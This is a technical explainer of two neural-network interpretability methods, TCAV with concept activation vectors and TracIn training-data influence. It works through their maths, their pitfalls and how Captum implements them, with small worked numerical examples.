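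t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

Scores from meaningless CAVs should fall above 0.5 about as often as below it, so their average should be near 0.5. Scores for a real concept should fall consistently on one side of 0.5. The test is two-sided, so a concept that reliably lowers the logit passes too. Kim and colleagues also halve the usual significance cutoff, a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses.

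In one layer of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, the concept "dotted" scored highly for zebras, but the result failed the test and was discarded. In the layers that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

Passing the test doesn't mean a concept matters much. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of only 0.52 over 500 runs gives a highly significant t of about 4.5. The 500 runs also share the same concept pictures, so the test can't detect a fault in those pictures. And a correction for two hypotheses is too small for a wide search. Trying 30 concepts in nine layers takes 270 tests, and at a cutoff of 0.025 about seven should pass by chance.

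### What Captum computes

A small example looks like this:

```python
stripes = Concept(0, "striped", striped_loader)
random_0 = Concept(3, "random_0", random_loader)

tcav = TCAV(model, layers=["inception4c"])
scores = tcav.interpret(
    zebra_photos, [[stripes, random_0]], target=340)

scores["0-3"]["inception4c"]["sign_count"]
```

Each inner list is an "experimental set", a group of concepts for one classifier to separate. For every set and layer, Captum runs the concept images through the model, flattens each activation into a vector and trains a classifier on the vectors. It then computes the gradient of the target logit for every input and takes the dot products. Captum returns the results in a nested dictionary, indexed by the concepts' IDs, then the layer, then the type of score.

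The default classifier is scikit-learn's `SGDClassifier`, a linear classifier that learns by stochastic gradient descent. Captum shuffles the pictures, holds back a third and measures the classifier's accuracy on that third. In GoogLeNet, the layer `inception4c` produces 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, or 100,352 numbers per picture. With 120 pictures of each kind, the classifier has 161 training pictures to set 100,352 weights. With that many weights, a linear classifier can almost always separate so few pictures perfectly, even with random labels, so only the accuracy on the held-back pictures shows whether it learned anything general. `interpret` doesn't return this accuracy, but Captum stores it with the CAV, here at `tcav.cavs["0-3"]["inception4c"].stats["accs"]`.

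The user can replace the default gradient with another layer attribution method, such as `LayerIntegratedGradients`. With `LayerIntegratedGradients`, `multiply_by_inputs` should be `False` so that the dot product is the average concept sensitivity along the path from the baseline's activation to the input's.

Captum returns two scores for each concept. `sign_count` is the TCAV score as Kim and colleagues defined it. The documentation and the code define `magnitude` differently. Captum's reference page, *Concept-based Interpretability*, defines it as the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the sensitivities, which is 2.0 / 2.2, or 0.91, in the five-photograph example. The published source code, in a copy from May 2026, takes the mean of the sensitivities, which is 0.36.

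Captum's `magnitude` can't be read as a share of the total effect, because it can be negative or greater than 1. The actual output in *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model* includes magnitudes of 1.75 and −1.75, although the magnitudes in the documentation's sample output, 0.6613 and 0.3387, add up to 1 as the ratios should.

The mean also depends on the length of the CAV. Kim and colleagues scale every CAV to length 1, but Captum uses the classifier's weights without rescaling them. Doubling the example's CAV to (1.2, 1.6) would double the mean to 0.72 but leave the sign count and the documented ratio unchanged. The length depends on how the classifier was trained and on the scale of the activations, so magnitudes from different layers or experimental sets aren't directly comparable.

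The GoogLeNet tutorial shows how much they can vary. It uses 120 striped pictures, two sets of 120 random pictures, 50 zebra photographs and `LayerIntegratedGradients` with five steps.

| Layer | Sign count, first random set | Sign count, second random set | Magnitude, first random set | Magnitude, second random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `inception4c` | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| `inception4d` | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.08 |
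| `inception4e` | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 1.17 |

In `inception4d`, changing the random pictures halved the magnitude for stripes but left the sign count at 1.

The −1.75 belongs to the random pictures. When a set has two concepts, the classifier learns a single weight vector w, and Captum uses −w for one concept and w for the other, so their sensitivities are exact opposites. The sign counts add up to 1 unless some sensitivity is exactly zero, and the magnitudes add up to 0. In the five-photograph example, the random pictures would have a sign count of 0.2 and a magnitude of −0.36. A plot with a tall bar for stripes next to a short one for random pictures therefore contains only one measurement. With three or more concepts, the classifier learns a separate weight vector for each concept against all the others together, and the scores no longer mirror each other in this way.

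Captum saves CAVs to disk and reuses them, looking them up by model ID, concept IDs and layer. `interpret` has no option to force Captum to retrain them. If a user improves the striped pictures but keeps the same IDs and folder, Captum will load the old CAV. The same can happen after retraining the model, because every model has the ID `default_model_id` unless the user chooses another. Using a new `save_path` or `model_id` avoids both problems.

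### The significance test is left to the user

`interpret` trains one CAV per experimental set and layer, and returns no p-value. To run the significance test that Kim and colleagues describe, the user has to supply many random sets and write the code for the comparison. PyTorch Concepts also omits the test from `torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score`, describing it as "experiment protocol" and leaving it to a separate example.

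Captum's GoogLeNet tutorial uses a different t-test from the original. It trains a classifier to separate stripes from each of four random sets, then compares the four scores for stripes with the four scores for the random pictures as if they were independent samples. But each random score is 1 minus the matching score for stripes, so the second sample adds no information. Including it multiplies t by √2 and doubles the degrees of freedom from three to six. A concept that reaches p = 0.05 in the tutorial's test would get about 0.18 in the original test on the same four scores.

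This makes little difference for zebras, whose scores for stripes were nearly 1 throughout, but it could matter for a concept that scores 0.6 or 0.7. A user can easily avoid it by testing the concept's scores against 0.5 and using many more than four random sets. As a useful control, the tutorial also trains random sets against each other and finds no significant difference. A user could also check whether the scores for stripes lie outside the range of those random scores.

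### Choosing the example pictures

A CAV represents whatever best separates the two sets of examples, which may not be what the user had in mind. For example, Captum's code for the film-review experiment in Meta's announcement defines "positive adjectives" with short texts such as "so good", padded with full stops to a length of seven tokens. The neutral examples are fragments of poems. The tutorial puts the adjectives in different positions, which is sensible because flattening gives every position its own weights. However, a classifier could separate the two sets just by counting full stops. The positive examples also include the word "grotesque".

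The tutorial reports a high "positive adjectives" score for three favourable sentences and a low one for three unfavourable sentences, and treats both results as expected. But the model has a single output, so both scores measure the concept's effect on the same number. One would expect praise to move that number in the same direction in good and bad reviews. The reversal is hard to reconcile with a CAV that simply represents praise, although three sentences of each kind are too few to conclude much.

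To check a CAV, Kim and colleagues suggest sorting other pictures by how closely their activations align with it. They trained a CAV on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest were pinstripes, so the CAV had probably picked up suits or ties. If sorting with a "striped" CAV put mostly curtains at the top, the user would know to collect better examples.

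Carefully labelled examples don't resolve this either. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene-classification network, once with each of two public collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The classifiers worked well on held-out pictures, ranking a random picture with the concept above a random one without it an average of 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal.

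The two versions of each concept's CAV were, on average, nearly perpendicular, so a CAV depends on more than the network and the concept. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged about 0.08 (0.078 in the paper's text, 0.087 in a table). It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly below zero for "rock". Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are the cause. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Another likely reason is that a classifier's weights needn't point in the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

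The experiment shows that a CAV depends partly on the pictures used to make it. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors and not the TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show how often the scores would disagree. Even perpendicular CAVs can agree on the sign for an input, since a gradient of (1, 1) has a positive dot product with both (1, 0) and (0, 1). They also tested only one network. Still, their advice to choose concept pictures that resemble the network's training data is sensible, and repeating the calculation with a second source of pictures takes little extra work.

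The second problem they raise is that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. They measured this with average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks the right pictures first, and adjusted it for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a widely used collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9% for the species.

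An explanation such as "the network recognised a bathroom because it saw a bathtub" assumes that the network can detect bathtubs. In these tests "bathtub" scored 11.1% and "bathroom" 43.3%, so the network could hardly have depended on detecting bathtubs to recognise bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn.

That may be too strict. A network can combine many weak signals, so a concept that is hard to detect might still contribute to a prediction. The tests also measured how well a linear classifier could learn each concept, and such a classifier might miss a concept that the network represents in another form. In both cases, though, TCAV still relies on the classifier's weight vector, which is a poor guide to what the network does with bathtubs if the classifier can't recognise them in new pictures.

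### Choosing the layer

The user must also choose which layer to examine. Kim and colleagues measured how accurately classifiers could detect concepts at each layer. Accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and other complex concepts rose in the later layers. A low score for a complex concept in an early layer may therefore mean only that the layer doesn't represent the concept yet.

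In most classifiers, a TCAV score of 1 is much weaker evidence at the last hidden layer than at a middle layer, even though the last hidden layer is closer to the prediction. Each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so its gradient with respect to those activations is the same for every input. The TCAV score must then be exactly 0 or 1 for any CAV, even a meaningless one, and fifty zebra photographs give no more information than one. In a middle layer, the gradients differ from photograph to photograph.

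Scores can also differ between layers. The concept may matter more to the prediction at one layer, or the classifier may be more accurate there, and it is hard to tell these explanations apart. Users should at least examine several layers, report the results for all of them, and read each score alongside its classifier's accuracy.

### Concepts without a single direction

TCAV needs a flat boundary between activations with the concept and activations without it. Training favors this kind of boundary between classes in the last hidden layer, because the logits are weighted sums of that layer's activations. It doesn't favor one for concepts, as *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) shows with a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras.

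Suppose the layer has two units and the four classes form clusters at the corners of a square:

- tigers at (1, 1)
- zebras at (−1, −1)
- lions at (1, −1)
- cows at (−1, 1)

A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the network can tell each class from the rest. But the striped animals are at opposite corners, and no straight line puts both of them on one side and the lions and cows on the other. With clusters of equal size, the best linear classifier for stripes is right only 75% of the time. The average striped activation and the average unstriped activation are both (0, 0), so the difference between them doesn't give a direction either. Yet the layer encodes whether an animal is striped, since the product of the two numbers is positive for striped animals and negative for the others.

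Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They measure how close two activations are with a kernel, a function that returns a larger number for closer activations. The concept density at a point is its average closeness to the concept examples minus its average closeness to the non-concept examples. In practice, they fit a support vector classifier, which can use the same kernel to draw a curved boundary. The concept activation region is the space on the concept's side of that boundary. They replace the TCAV score with TCAR, the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the region.

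"Concept Activation Regions" compares linear and curved boundaries for separating the activations of examples with a concept from those without it. The tests used networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, with 200 examples containing each concept and 200 without it. The curved boundaries were more accurate on new examples, especially in the later layers. The paper suggests that linear separation is easier in the early layers because the activation vectors there have more entries.

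For each class and concept, they then calculated the share of examples that people had labelled as showing the concept, and correlated this share with each score.

| Data | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV does, which is true if "association" means how often the concept appears in the class. TCAR applies a concept detector to the class's inputs, so it should match the labels. Its formula contains no logit or gradient, so a network could represent a concept accurately but ignore it when making the prediction, and TCAR would still be high.

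TCAV tests whether more of a concept would raise the model's output for a class, not whether the concept describes that class. In one reported failure, TCAV links yellow wings to American crows, which are black. The score is wrong as a description of crows, but it could be right about the network, whose output for "crow" might rise if the activations moved in the direction of the yellow-wings concept.

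The comparison also used the last hidden layer, where TCAV is weakest. Crabbé and van der Schaar took gradients of the class probability instead of the logit, so the gradients can vary in direction between inputs when there are many classes. But with only two classes and the usual softmax output, the gradient points in the same direction for every input. If the heartbeat network is built this way, TCAV could only return 0 or 1 for each concept and could not match a proportion in between.

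None of this fixes TCAV when a concept has no single direction. A user can check for this problem by fitting a nonlinear classifier to the same activations. If the nonlinear classifier is much more accurate on held-out images than the linear one, the CAV is missing something that the layer represents. A single direction is often enough. In a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, Crabbé and van der Schaar used linear boundaries for five tumour grades and reached accuracies between 90% and 100%.

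Captum doesn't offer concept activation regions. It accepts custom classifiers, but each must return one weight per number in the activation, which a classifier with a curved boundary generally can't do.

### From a small step to a concept's effect

Even with good example images, a suitable layer and an accurate linear classifier, the effect of a tiny step towards "striped" can be a misleading guide to how the model's prediction would change without the stripes.

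For example, let s be the strength of "striped" in a layer, and suppose that the zebra logit is 4s − s². The logit rises until s reaches 2 and then falls. If s is 3 in every zebra photograph, the slope is −2 each time and the TCAV score is 0. Removing the stripes completely would lower the logit from 3 to 0, so the score doesn't show that stripes count against "zebra" overall.

Using Integrated Gradients inside TCAV helps here because the average slope between s = 0 and s = 3 is 1, so every sensitivity becomes positive and the score rises to 1. As in ordinary Integrated Gradients, the user has to choose a baseline, and here its activation must contain no stripes. The baseline's activation usually differs from the photograph's in many other ways too, so the path between them changes more than the stripes.

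A step along the CAV has a similar problem, because it may lead to an activation that no real picture would produce. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest a more direct test. A generative model makes versions of the same picture with and without the concept, and the user compares the network's predictions for them.

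## TracIn: following a training example through gradient descent

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn, a method for tracing a network's predictions back to its training data. Mukund Sundararajan worked on both TracIn and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients divides up the change in a logit along a path from the baseline to the input, and TracIn similarly divides up the change in a loss along the path that the network's parameters take during training.

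### From a training step to a score

In its simplest form, stochastic gradient descent uses one training example per step. Suppose we choose a test example before training starts and measure its loss before and after every step. ("Test example" here means any example whose prediction we want to explain, even one from the training set.) The idealised influence of a training example z on a test example z′ is the total fall in the loss on z′ over the steps that used z:

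TracInIdeal(z, z′) = Σₜ [ℓ(θₜ, z′) − ℓ(θₜ₊₁, z′)], over the steps t that used z

Here ℓ is the loss and θₜ stands for the parameters before step t. Each step uses exactly one example, so adding up the influences of all the training examples counts every step once. After T steps, the total is

[ℓ(θ₀, z′) − ℓ(θ₁, z′)] + [ℓ(θ₁, z′) − ℓ(θ₂, z′)] + … + [ℓ(θ_T₋₁, z′) − ℓ(θ_T, z′)] = ℓ(θ₀, z′) − ℓ(θ_T, z′)

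The intermediate losses cancel, so the influences add up to the total decrease in test loss during training. This is TracIn's counterpart to completeness.

Measuring the test loss at every step is impractical, so Pruthi and colleagues estimate the change instead. For a small step, the change in the test loss is roughly the dot product of its gradient with the change in the parameters. Gradient descent changes the parameters by −ηₜ∇ℓ(θₜ, z), where ηₜ is the learning rate, which gives

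ℓ(θₜ, z′) − ℓ(θₜ₊₁, z′) ≈ ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)

The TracIn score is the sum of this estimate over the steps that used z.

A linear model with two weights is enough to check the estimate by hand. The model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is (prediction − y) × x. Both weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The test point is x = (1, 0) with y = 1. At the starting weights, the model predicts 0 for this point, so the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (−1, 0). The table compares a first training step on a correctly labelled point with one on a mislabelled point.

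| | Correctly labelled | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Training point | x = (1, 1), y = 1 | x = (1, 0), y = −1 |
| Gradient | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| TracIn score | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Weights after the step | (0.1, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0) |
| Test loss after the step | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| Actual fall in the test loss | 0.095 | −0.105 |

The correctly labelled point is a proponent, because its score is positive, and the mislabelled point is an opponent. Both scores are off by 0.005 because the loss curves upwards, so the straight-line estimate overstates a fall and understates a rise. The error grows with the square of the learning rate. At a learning rate of 1, the first point would score 1, but the test loss can't fall by more than its starting value of 0.5.

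The idealised influence also depends on the order of the examples. If the mislabelled point comes first, the correct point lowers the test loss by 0.115 instead of 0.095, because the model has a larger error to correct. Another training run would shuffle the examples differently and give them different influences.

### Minibatches and checkpoints

Most training uses a batch of examples in each step, and the idealised definition doesn't extend to batches, because there is no obvious way to divide one measured change in the loss among several examples. The estimate does divide naturally. The gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients, so each of the b examples gets its own term:

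TracIn(z, z′) = (1/b) Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z), over the steps t whose batch contained z

If the two points in the table form one batch, they score 0.05 and −0.05. The step moves the weights to (0, 0.05), which leaves the test prediction at 0 and the test loss at 0.5. The scores show two canceling effects that can't be seen from the loss alone.

Pruthi and colleagues tested the estimate on a small network with 240,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits. For 100 test images, they compared the estimated change in the loss at each training step with the actual change and found a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence that the formula accurately estimates a whole batch's effect, but it doesn't test how the formula divides that effect among the batch's examples. The estimate might also be less accurate for a larger network with a higher learning rate.

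The method still requires the parameters at every step, which almost nobody saves. The practical version, TracInCP, uses k saved checkpoints instead:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(θᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(θᵢ, z′), for checkpoints i = 1 to k

The derivation assumes that, between checkpoints, training visits each example exactly once and the learning rate stays constant. It then approximates the parameters at each visit with those saved at the next checkpoint. Saving a checkpoint after every epoch, which is one pass through the training data, meets the first assumption, but in practice users often keep fewer. For a network trained for 270 epochs on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, Pruthi and colleagues used nine checkpoints, one every 30 epochs.

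TracInCP also drops the factor 1/b. With a constant batch size this doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes each checkpoint's term b times the estimated effect of one visit on the loss. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, b is 1,000. The scores for all training examples therefore don't add up to the fall in the test loss, and Captum returns no equivalent of the convergence delta to measure the gap. A user who has a checkpoint for every epoch can make a rough check by dividing the total by the batch size and comparing it with the actual fall.

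The formula uses every training example at every checkpoint, so it ignores the order in which training visited them. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as an improvement in one sense, because the order is an accident of a single run. They also interpret the score as the estimated effect of visiting the example at each checkpoint, which allows one to score photographs that were never in the training set. The calculation is the same whether or not a photograph was in the training set, so a high score is not evidence that it was.

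The choice of checkpoints matters because gradients change during training. Pruthi and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints while the loss is falling steadily, with more of them where it falls faster. They advise against the very beginning, when the loss fluctuates, and the period after convergence, when the gradients are tiny. In the digit network, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the final checkpoint. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some CIFAR-10 images, the checkpoint at epoch 30 found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, while the one at epoch 150 found more of the mislabelled trucks. Captum can compute scores from only the final parameters of a downloaded model, but they are likely to be noisy and to miss whatever the network learned early.

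### Momentum, Adam and other departures from the formula

TracIn's derivation assumes that training on an example moves the parameters directly against the gradient of that example's loss. This is true of plain gradient descent, but few people train large networks that way.

With momentum, each step repeats part of the previous ones, so an example's gradient keeps moving the parameters after its own step. At the common setting of 0.9, the total movement is ten times the initial one, and most of it happens during steps that use other examples. If the test gradient changes little over those steps, momentum multiplies all the scores by about the same number, so their ranking stays the same.

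Adam, a popular optimiser, causes more trouble because it divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large that parameter's gradients usually are. Suppose the training gradient is (1, 0.1), the test gradient is (1, −2), and gradients for the two parameters usually have sizes of about 1 and 0.1. The plain dot product is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which makes the training example a proponent. If we ignore momentum, Adam would move both parameters by the same amount, so the product becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and the example is actually an opponent.

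Pruthi and colleagues note that the step-by-step formula has to change for optimisers such as Adam, but they expect the checkpoint formula to keep its form. They applied the checkpoint formula to a network trained with Adam to predict Californian house prices. They don't report a comparison with scores corrected for Adam, so that experiment doesn't test their expectation. Captum multiplies each checkpoint's result by a single number, so it can't represent the different step sizes that Adam uses for each parameter.

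Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, also changes the test loss, and TracIn assigns that change to no example.

### What Captum computes

A call to the general class, `TracInCP`, can look like this:

```python
def load(model, path):
    saved = torch.load(path)
    model.load_state_dict(saved["weights"])
    return saved["learning_rate"]

tracin = TracInCP(
    model, train_set, checkpoints="checkpoints",
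    checkpoints_load_func=load, batch_size=100,
    loss_fn=nn.CrossEntropyLoss(reduction="none"))

indices, scores = tracin.influence((photos, labels), k=5)
```

With `k=5`, Captum returns the five training examples with the highest scores for each test photograph, or the five with the lowest scores if the user adds `proponents=False`. Because Captum selects examples by rank, a list of "proponents" can contain negative scores when few examples helped. Without `k`, `TracInCP` returns a table with a row for each test example and a column for each training example.

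The learning rate enters only through the loading function. In Captum, this function loads a checkpoint's parameters into the model and returns a number, which the class multiplies by that checkpoint's dot products. The default loader returns the learning rate if the file contains it. Many checkpoint files hold only parameters, and for those the loader returns a fixed value, which gives every checkpoint the same weight. A user can check which value the default loader returns by calling it on one checkpoint, or can write a loader like the one above instead.

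Equal weights can change the scores a lot. In the CIFAR-10 experiment the learning rate fell a thousandfold during training, so the formula gives a gradient product at the end a thousandth of the weight it would get near the start. Pruthi and colleagues found that equal weights worked about as well for finding mislabelled images, but they didn't report the same comparison for lists of proponents.

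The score depends on the label the user supplies with the test photograph. If the network mistakes a zebra for a horse and the user supplies the correct label, the proponents are the training examples that pushed the network towards "zebra". To find what led to the mistake, the user can look at the opponents or supply the label "horse" instead.

A separate `test_loss_fn` lets the user explain something other than the test loss. Captum's *Influential Examples* reference page suggests the logit of a fixed class, but this reverses the usual meaning of the sign. A positive score means that training on the example lowered the function's value, so an example that raises the logit gets a negative score. In the linear model above, the correctly labelled point raised the test prediction from 0 to 0.1, but with the prediction as the test function it scores −0.1 and appears as an opponent. Returning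 the negative of the logit restores the usual meaning.

With `aggregate=True`, `TracInCP` gives each training example one score for the whole test set, which is the sum of its scores on the individual test examples. It adds up the test gradients first and then takes a single dot product with the sum, which gives the same result with much less memory. Positive and negative scores can cancel in the total, so a training photograph that helps with zebras and hurts with horses can end up with a score near zero.

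Self-influence is the score of a training example on itself. Here the two gradients are the same, so the formula becomes

Σᵢ ηᵢ ‖∇ℓ(θᵢ, z)‖²

which is the squared length of the gradient, weighted by the learning rate and added up over the checkpoints. It can't be negative. A high value marks an example that the network fits badly at some of the checkpoints, and for this reason people use it to look for wrong labels. Again the checkpoints matter. With both weights of the linear model at 0, the correctly labelled point has a self-influence of 0.2 and the mislabelled one only 0.1. At the weights (1, 0), which fit the correct point exactly, the values are 0 and 0.4.

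`TracInCP` takes a lot of computation because each call recomputes the gradient of every training example at every checkpoint. With 50,000 training images and nine checkpoints, that is 450,000 gradients per call, and PyTorch has to compute many of them one example at a time. Captum can compute the gradients for a whole batch together, but only for convolutional and fully connected layers.

Captum also reloads every checkpoint for every batch, and the default batch size is one, so the same call would load a checkpoint from disk 450,000 times. A batch size of 100 cuts this to 4,500, but larger batches need more memory because the class holds a separate gradient for each example. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25.6 million parameters, the gradients of 100 photographs take up about 10 gigabytes. For self-influence, setting `outer_loop_by_checkpoints=True` makes Captum load each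 checkpoint only once.

Captum leaves the model with the parameters of the last checkpoint it loaded, so anyone who then runs Integrated Gradients on the same model object should reload the final parameters first.

### The shortcut through the last layer

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to use the gradients of fewer layers. The `layers` argument of `TracInCP` selects which layers to use. `TracInCPFast` uses only the last fully connected layer, where the dot product has a simple form.

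Let x be the layer's input for a training example, which is the activation of the last hidden layer, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The gradient for the weight that links hidden unit j to logit i is gᵢ × xⱼ. With x′ and g′ for the test example, the dot product over all the weights separates into two smaller ones:

Σᵢⱼ (gᵢxⱼ)(g′ᵢx′ⱼ) = (g · g′)(x · x′)

The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs. The full dot product takes about two million multiplications, while the two smaller dot products take 3,048 in total. The calculation needs no backward pass through the earlier layers. Captum's documentation says the result exactly equals the one from ordinary gradients, which is true for the layer's weights. If the layer also has a bias, including its gradient would change x · x′ to x · x′ + 1, but `TracInCPFast` omits the added 1.

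In the formula, x · x′ is large when the network represents the two photographs similarly, and g · g′ compares its errors on them. For the usual classification loss, g is the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Suppose the network distinguishes only horses from zebras, so g has two entries, with the horse entry first.

- A test zebra to which the network gives a 60% probability of "zebra" has g′ = (0.4, −0.4).
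- A training zebra at 90% has g = (0.1, −0.1), so g · g′ is 0.08.
- A training zebra at 90% that someone mislabelled "horse" has g = (−0.9, 0.9), so g · g′ is −0.72.

When two examples share a label, the product of their errors can't be negative, because each component of g has the same sign as the matching component of g′. In many classifiers the last hidden layer follows a ReLU, so x · x′ can't be negative either. In such a network, `TracInCPFast` can never list a training zebra as an opponent of a test zebra, even if the training photograph is misleading. With two classes, the sign of the score shows only whether the labels match.

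Pruthi and colleagues applied the last-layer method to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with three checkpoints and 1.28 million training images, and found that the proponents were mostly images with the same label as the test image. The last-layer arithmetic would favour this result even in a poor network. The opponents are more interesting, and included castles for a church and French bulldogs for a Boston bull terrier, which could well be classes that are hard for the network to separate. For a chameleon, they included another lizard but also broccoli and jackfruit.

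The last layer also reflects only part of what training does. A photograph of a striped fabric might have helped an early layer to detect stripes, which later helped with zebras. Its last-layer score leaves out that help because it depends only on the errors and on how similar the final representations are. With enough compute, a user can run `TracInCP` with all the layers on a sample of the training data to check whether the ranking is similar.

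### Storing vectors for repeated searches

`TracInCPFast` still processes the whole training set on every call, but `TracInCPFastRandProj` processes it only once, when the user creates the object. For each training example, it multiplies every gᵢ by every xⱼ at each checkpoint, scales the products by the square root of the learning rate, and joins the results from all checkpoints into one vector. The influence score is the dot product of the training and test vectors. Captum finds proponents by searching for the largest dot products with Annoy, a library for approximate nearest-neighbour search, and finds opponents by reversing the sign of the test vector and searching again.

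For ResNet-50 and ImageNet with three checkpoints, each vector would hold about six million numbers, and the vectors for the whole training set would take up some 31 terabytes. Captum uses random projection to shorten them. It multiplies g and x by two matrices of random numbers, each of which produces a much shorter vector, and combines the short vectors instead. The scores are correct on average over the possible random matrices, but each score contains some error, which shrinks as the projection gets longer. Pruthi and colleagues projected their ImageNet gradients to 1,472 numbers. At about that length per checkpoint, storage falls to roughly 22 gigabytes.

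Despite the class's name, Captum doesn't project the vectors unless the user sets `projection_dim`. By default, it tries to store the full vectors in memory. The class also has no method for self-influence, because that calculation doesn't need stored vectors and `TracInCPFast` can do it exactly.

The class also appears to have a bug in how it handles a separate `test_loss_fn`. According to its documentation, the training vectors use the ordinary loss, but in a copy of the source code from autumn 2025, both the training and the test vectors use the test function. If that function returns the "zebra" logit, g is the same for every photograph, and the training labels have no effect. The score is then x · x′ weighted by the learning rate, which measures similarity rather than influence. `TracInCPFast` applies the two functions correctly, so it is safer for this purpose.

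### Why large gradients dominate

A dot product grows with the length of both vectors, so a training example with a large gradient can have a large score even when that gradient points in a rather different direction from the test gradient. In the horse and zebra example, the mislabelled photograph had nine times the effect of the correctly labelled one, although the network was equally confident about both.

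Pruthi and colleagues saw this in a network that sorts Wikipedia articles into 14 categories. Misclassified training articles had high losses and large gradients, and they appeared as strong proponents or opponents of many different test articles. The researchers removed them from the lists to get a clearer pattern. The top three opponents of an article about Manuel Azaña, a Spanish prime minister, were then articles about artists with links to politics: a poet and politician, a singer and politician, and a musician whose father was a politician. The researchers filtered the ImageNet lists in the same way, so the published examples look tidier than what a user will get from Captum.

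The large scores are correct, because a badly fitted example moves the parameters further in a step and so changes the test loss more. But the same outliers also appear in the lists for horses, trucks and frogs, so they are little help in finding which training photographs matter for this particular zebra.

The usual remedy is to divide by the lengths of the gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. Captum's TracIn classes have no option for this, but a user can calculate a version of it from two of their outputs:

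normalised score = influence of z on z′ / √(self-influence of z × self-influence of z′)

The TracInCP score is the dot product of two long vectors, one for the training example and one for the test example. Each vector joins the example's gradients from all the checkpoints, scaled by the square root of the learning rate. An example's self-influence is the squared length of its vector, so dividing the score by the square roots of both self-influences gives a value between −1 and 1. For a single test example, dividing by the square root of the training example's self-influence alone gives the same ranking.

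Normalised scores no longer estimate changes in the loss, so their sum has no useful meaning. An example that the network already fitted almost perfectly, and that barely moved the parameters, can rank first because its tiny gradient points in nearly the same direction as the test example's. Normalised self-influence is 1 for every example, so it can't be used to find wrong labels. The original scores are therefore better for searching the training set for faults, and the normalised ones for finding examples that relate specifically to one prediction.

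### How influence functions differ

PyPI's description of Captum refers to "TracIn influence functions", which mixes up two methods. An influence function describes retraining with slightly less weight on one example, and in the form that Captum uses, the score is

∇ℓ(θ, z) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z′)

where θ stands for the final parameters and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. Pruthi and colleagues give the same formula with a minus sign, because they describe the effect of giving the example more weight. In Captum's version, a positive score means that the test loss would rise if the example counted less, so positive scores mark helpful examples, as in TracIn.

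The inverse Hessian is used to calculate how far the optimum moves when the weight of a training example changes slightly. The change pushes the parameters along that example's gradient. They move farther in directions where the training loss is flat than where it curves steeply, because steep curvature means the other examples' gradients soon balance the push. Multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for this by dividing the gradient in each direction by the curvature there.

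For example, a model might predict the same number for every input and be trained on the values 1, 1 and 4. With half the squared error as the loss, the best prediction is their average, 2, and the Hessian is 1. For a test value of 1, the loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1. The gradient for the training value 4 is −2, so its influence score is −2. Removing that example takes away a third of the total weight, so the predicted fall in test loss is 2/3. The actual fall is 0.5, because the average drops to 1. The two differ because the formula describes a tiny change in weight, and removing one of three examples is a large change.

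TracIn, by contrast, describes the actual training run, so the two methods can give different results for duplicated examples. It needs no Hessian and doesn't rely on the assumption that training reached an optimum, which Pruthi and colleagues consider a poor one for modern networks.

Influence functions also take more work to set up. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so even for the digit network, with 240,000 parameters, it has 57.6 billion entries and takes up about 230 gigabytes. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the notes for version 0.8.0 describes Captum's two ways of handling this. `NaiveInfluenceFunction` builds the whole Hessian, which is possible only for small models or a few layers. `ArnoldiInfluenceFunction` avoids building it by using a method from *Scaling Up Influence Functions* by Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, who applied it to language and vision models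 with several hundred million parameters.

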